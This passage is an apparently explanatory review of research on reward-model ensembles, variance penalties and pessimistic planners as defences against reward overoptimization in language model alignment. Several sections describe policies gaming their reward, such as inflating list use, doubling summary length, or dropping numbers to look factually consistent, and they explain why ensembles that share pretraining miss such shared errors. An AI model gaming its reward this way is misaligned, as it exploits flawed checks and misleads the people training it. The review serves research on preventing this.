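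*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) gives an idea of how large these offsets can be. Ten identically configured reward models scored answers on a scale from 1 to 20. On each of four test sets, the median variance of their scores for the preferred answer was between 3.8 and 5.1. The variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, which cancels any offset a model adds to both, averaged 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. On reasoning prompts, almost all the disagreement between models was therefore about the offset, which doesn't affect which answer is better.

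### Caution and random label errors

Coste and colleagues trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members that shared a pretrained model and training data and differed only in their random seeds. In one condition the labels were clean. In the other, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree with one another at about that rate.

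In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules improved on a single reward model. With the 44-million-parameter models, they raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy, but the two cautious rules did not. The table shows how often the gold model scored each ensemble's answers above those from a single reward model, with noisy labels and c = 0.5.

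| Optimization method | Size of each reward model | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Risk aversion adds little in best-of-n sampling, where most of the gain comes from using an ensemble. It adds 7 or 8 points in reinforcement learning, which can move the policy much further from the original model. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the reward models rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy optimized their mean, but rose by only about 20% with a small variance penalty. Optimizing the mean evidently moved the policy towards answers on which the reward models disagreed, and some of the high scores there were mistakes.

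A KL penalty provides some of the same protection. Without one, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization in PPO but didn't eliminate it. With a small penalty weight of 0.01, they prevented it with no noticeable loss of quality. With noisy labels, the mean did best at a weight of 0.1. Preventing overoptimization with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which made the answers considerably worse.

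This setup favours ensembles. Flipping labels at random creates errors that differ between members depending on the seed, and both averaging and caution are good at removing such errors. Mistakes shared by all raters or all reward models would not produce disagreement.

### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on the reward data. This let them build ensembles of five whose members either shared a pretrained model or were pretrained separately. The tasks were summarizing online posts, producing helpful dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with a news article.

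Reward models reproduced more of another model's inflated score when the two shared a pretrained model. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summaries had an average score of 2.88 under that model. The average was 2.63 under reward models with the same pretraining and 2.35 under those with different pretraining. Before selection, all three averages were 0.67.

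The likely reason is that the comparisons determine a reward model's scores only for answers like those in the data. For other answers, the score depends on how the model extrapolates from features it learned in pretraining. Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights have the same features, so they tend to extrapolate in the same direction. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to a shared base model.

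Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a larger reward model and with a separate language model that had not seen the reward data. Their cautious rule subtracts one standard deviation (SD) instead of a multiple of the variance. The next table gives the larger reward model's scores for dialogue policies trained by reinforcement learning on the smallest reward models. The KL penalty shrinks down the table, so optimization gets stronger.

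| KL penalty weight | Single model | Shared pretraining, mean | Shared pretraining, mean − SD | Separate pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean − SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

The single model's column clearly shows overoptimization. Under strong optimization, pretraining the ensemble members separately helps much more than the cautious rule of subtracting the standard deviation. The cautious rule improves results slightly when the members share their pretraining but worsens them when they don't. With the largest reward models and separate pretraining, the mean and the cautious rule scored nearly the same even at the weakest penalty, at 2.65 and 2.69 respectively.

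In best-of-n sampling, the mean usually performed best or nearly best. With the largest reward models and separate pretraining, answers chosen by the mean beat the original policy's on 90.0% of summarization prompts and 81.6% of dialogue prompts. The corresponding figures were 88.3% and 79.2% for the minimum, and 85.3% and 77.9% for a single reward model. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only on summarization with smaller reward models.

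No rule for combining the scores of an ensemble's members removed the mistakes that every member made. About 8% of the dialogue answers in the human data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble the share rose to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual consistency, they became short and left out numbers, because a summary that makes few claims is rarely wrong. Cautious rules did not prevent these changes because all the members scored them highly.

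The evaluation can also share these mistakes. The judge that was not trained on the reward data detected more reward hacking than the one trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble. Coste and colleagues' gold model defines true quality in their experiment, so it can't have this problem. That makes their measurements cleaner but further removed from what people want.

Much later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared model and got gold scores similar to those from three complete models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews a comparison in which members with small trainable additions throughout a shared model were less prone to reward hacking than members that differed only in the output layer. Both approaches save computation by having members share pretraining, which was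 the main source of common errors in Eisenstein and colleagues' results.

### Variance-aware training

A cautious planner can also leave the scores alone and restrict how far the policy moves. Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, proposed keeping a language model from moving too far in directions where the reward model is unsure. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, do this by multiplying the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its score. The policy can then change freely where the reward models agree, but it needs a larger expected gain to change where they disagree. (The paper's formula for the resulting policy divides each score by its variance, which would make the policy depend on the arbitrary zero. The exact solution subtracts an amount specific to each prompt before dividing, so the zero cancels.)

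They prove that a version of this policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to do worse than the original model, provided that the errors in the scores are normal, independent and zero on average. The theorem doesn't guarantee a higher average reward. Independence is a strong assumption, because an offset that raises all of a reward model's scores for a prompt counts as variance even though it doesn't change how the responses are ranked.

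Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on seven combinations of language model and reward source, training 80 policies with it and 80 with ordinary PPO for each combination. Average true reward was statistically indistinguishable between the two in all seven, but it varied much less from run to run with the new method. The chance of ending up below the original model also fell in every combination. It fell from 29% to 5% in the best-known ensemble case, a small GPT-2 policy with ten reward models, and from 48% to 41% in the least favourable case. This matters to a developer who can afford only one training run.

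Only the GPT-2 test compares risk aversion with using an ensemble mean. In the other six tests, a prompted language model gave an interval for each answer's score. Training used a random point in that interval as the score, and evaluation treated the midpoint as the true score. The training scores were therefore centred on the true score by design, and a planner that used the midpoint would have been optimizing the same reward used in evaluation.

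Recent work on best-of-n sampling has a similar gap. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that are out of distribution for the reward model, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. It compares this method with the same reward model without the penalty, which is evidence on whether caution beats a single estimate but not on whether it beats an average of several estimates.

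The evidence that cautious rules beat the mean therefore still comes mostly from Coste and colleagues' noisy reinforcement learning experiments, which used reward models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. With Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models, at 3 billion parameters, the mean does slightly better in best-of-n sampling, and neither rule is clearly better in reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n comparisons above, caution lowers average quality at that size by at most 2.4 percentage points. These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the results may not carry over to them. Larger reward models should make fewer random errors, which weakens the argument for caution, but stronger optimization would find more of the errors that remain.

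### What pessimism can guarantee

Theoretical work explains more clearly when caution helps. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose between answers according to the usual comparison model. They compare a plain planner with a pessimistic one. The plain planner finds the weights that best fit the comparisons and picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. The pessimistic planner builds a confidence set of weights that fit the data reasonably well and picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set, measured relative to a reference point v.

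The plain planner fails in a constructed case with four answers. Answers A and B have a harmful feature with weight −1, and A and D have a useful one with weight 0.1, so the true rewards are −0.9 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and 0.1 for D. The data contain n − 1 comparisons of A with B, which give information only about the useful feature's weight, and one comparison of B with C. With probability 0.27, the person mistakenly picks B over C. The best-fitting weight for the harmful feature is then positive, and the plain planner chooses A or B and loses at least 1 compared with choosing D. The average loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, because only one comparison gives information about the harmful feature's weight.

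With C as the reference point, the pessimistic planner handles this case well. D differs from C only in the useful feature, which the data measure accurately, whereas A and B also depend on the harmful one. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The general bound, leaving out a small regularization term, is that with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖

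Here d is the number of features, φ* is the best policy's average feature vector, and Σ is a matrix that records how much the compared answers differed in each direction. The last factor measures coverage and is large if the best policy differs from the reference in ways that the comparisons rarely tested. The bound requires good coverage only of the best policy, not of every policy the planner might consider, so researchers call this condition partial coverage. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case over problems with the same coverage.

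A mean planner would make the plain planner's mistake too. If its prior for the uncertain feature is symmetric around 0, one comparison in favour of B makes the posterior mean positive, and the planner picks A. Averaged over the prior, though, following the comparison can still be better than pessimism. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be −1 or +1. A planner that follows the single comparison errs 27% of the time and loses 0.27 on average. A pessimist who always picks D loses nothing if the weight is −1 but loses 1 if it is +1, an average of 0.5. The coverage assumption rules out a weight of +1, because A would then be the best answer and the data hardly cover it. Pessimism does better when good answers resemble the ones people have already compared, but it misses high-reward answers that don't.

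*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends pessimism to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The pessimistic version trains several policies on different parts of the data and converts each into an implied reward function. It centres these functions using held-out answers to the same prompt, so that they share a zero point, and then takes the minimum reward for each answer.

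The choice of v, the feature vector whose reward is set to zero, can determine whether the guarantee is useful. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which is B in their four-answer example. Measured from B, the well-tested alternative is A, while C and D both depend on the feature that only one comparison tested. The coverage factor for D then grows like √n, which cancels the benefit of more data. The pessimistic planner chooses A, with a loss of 1, whichever way that single comparison came out. A worst-case robot with Short as its reference plan has the same problem.
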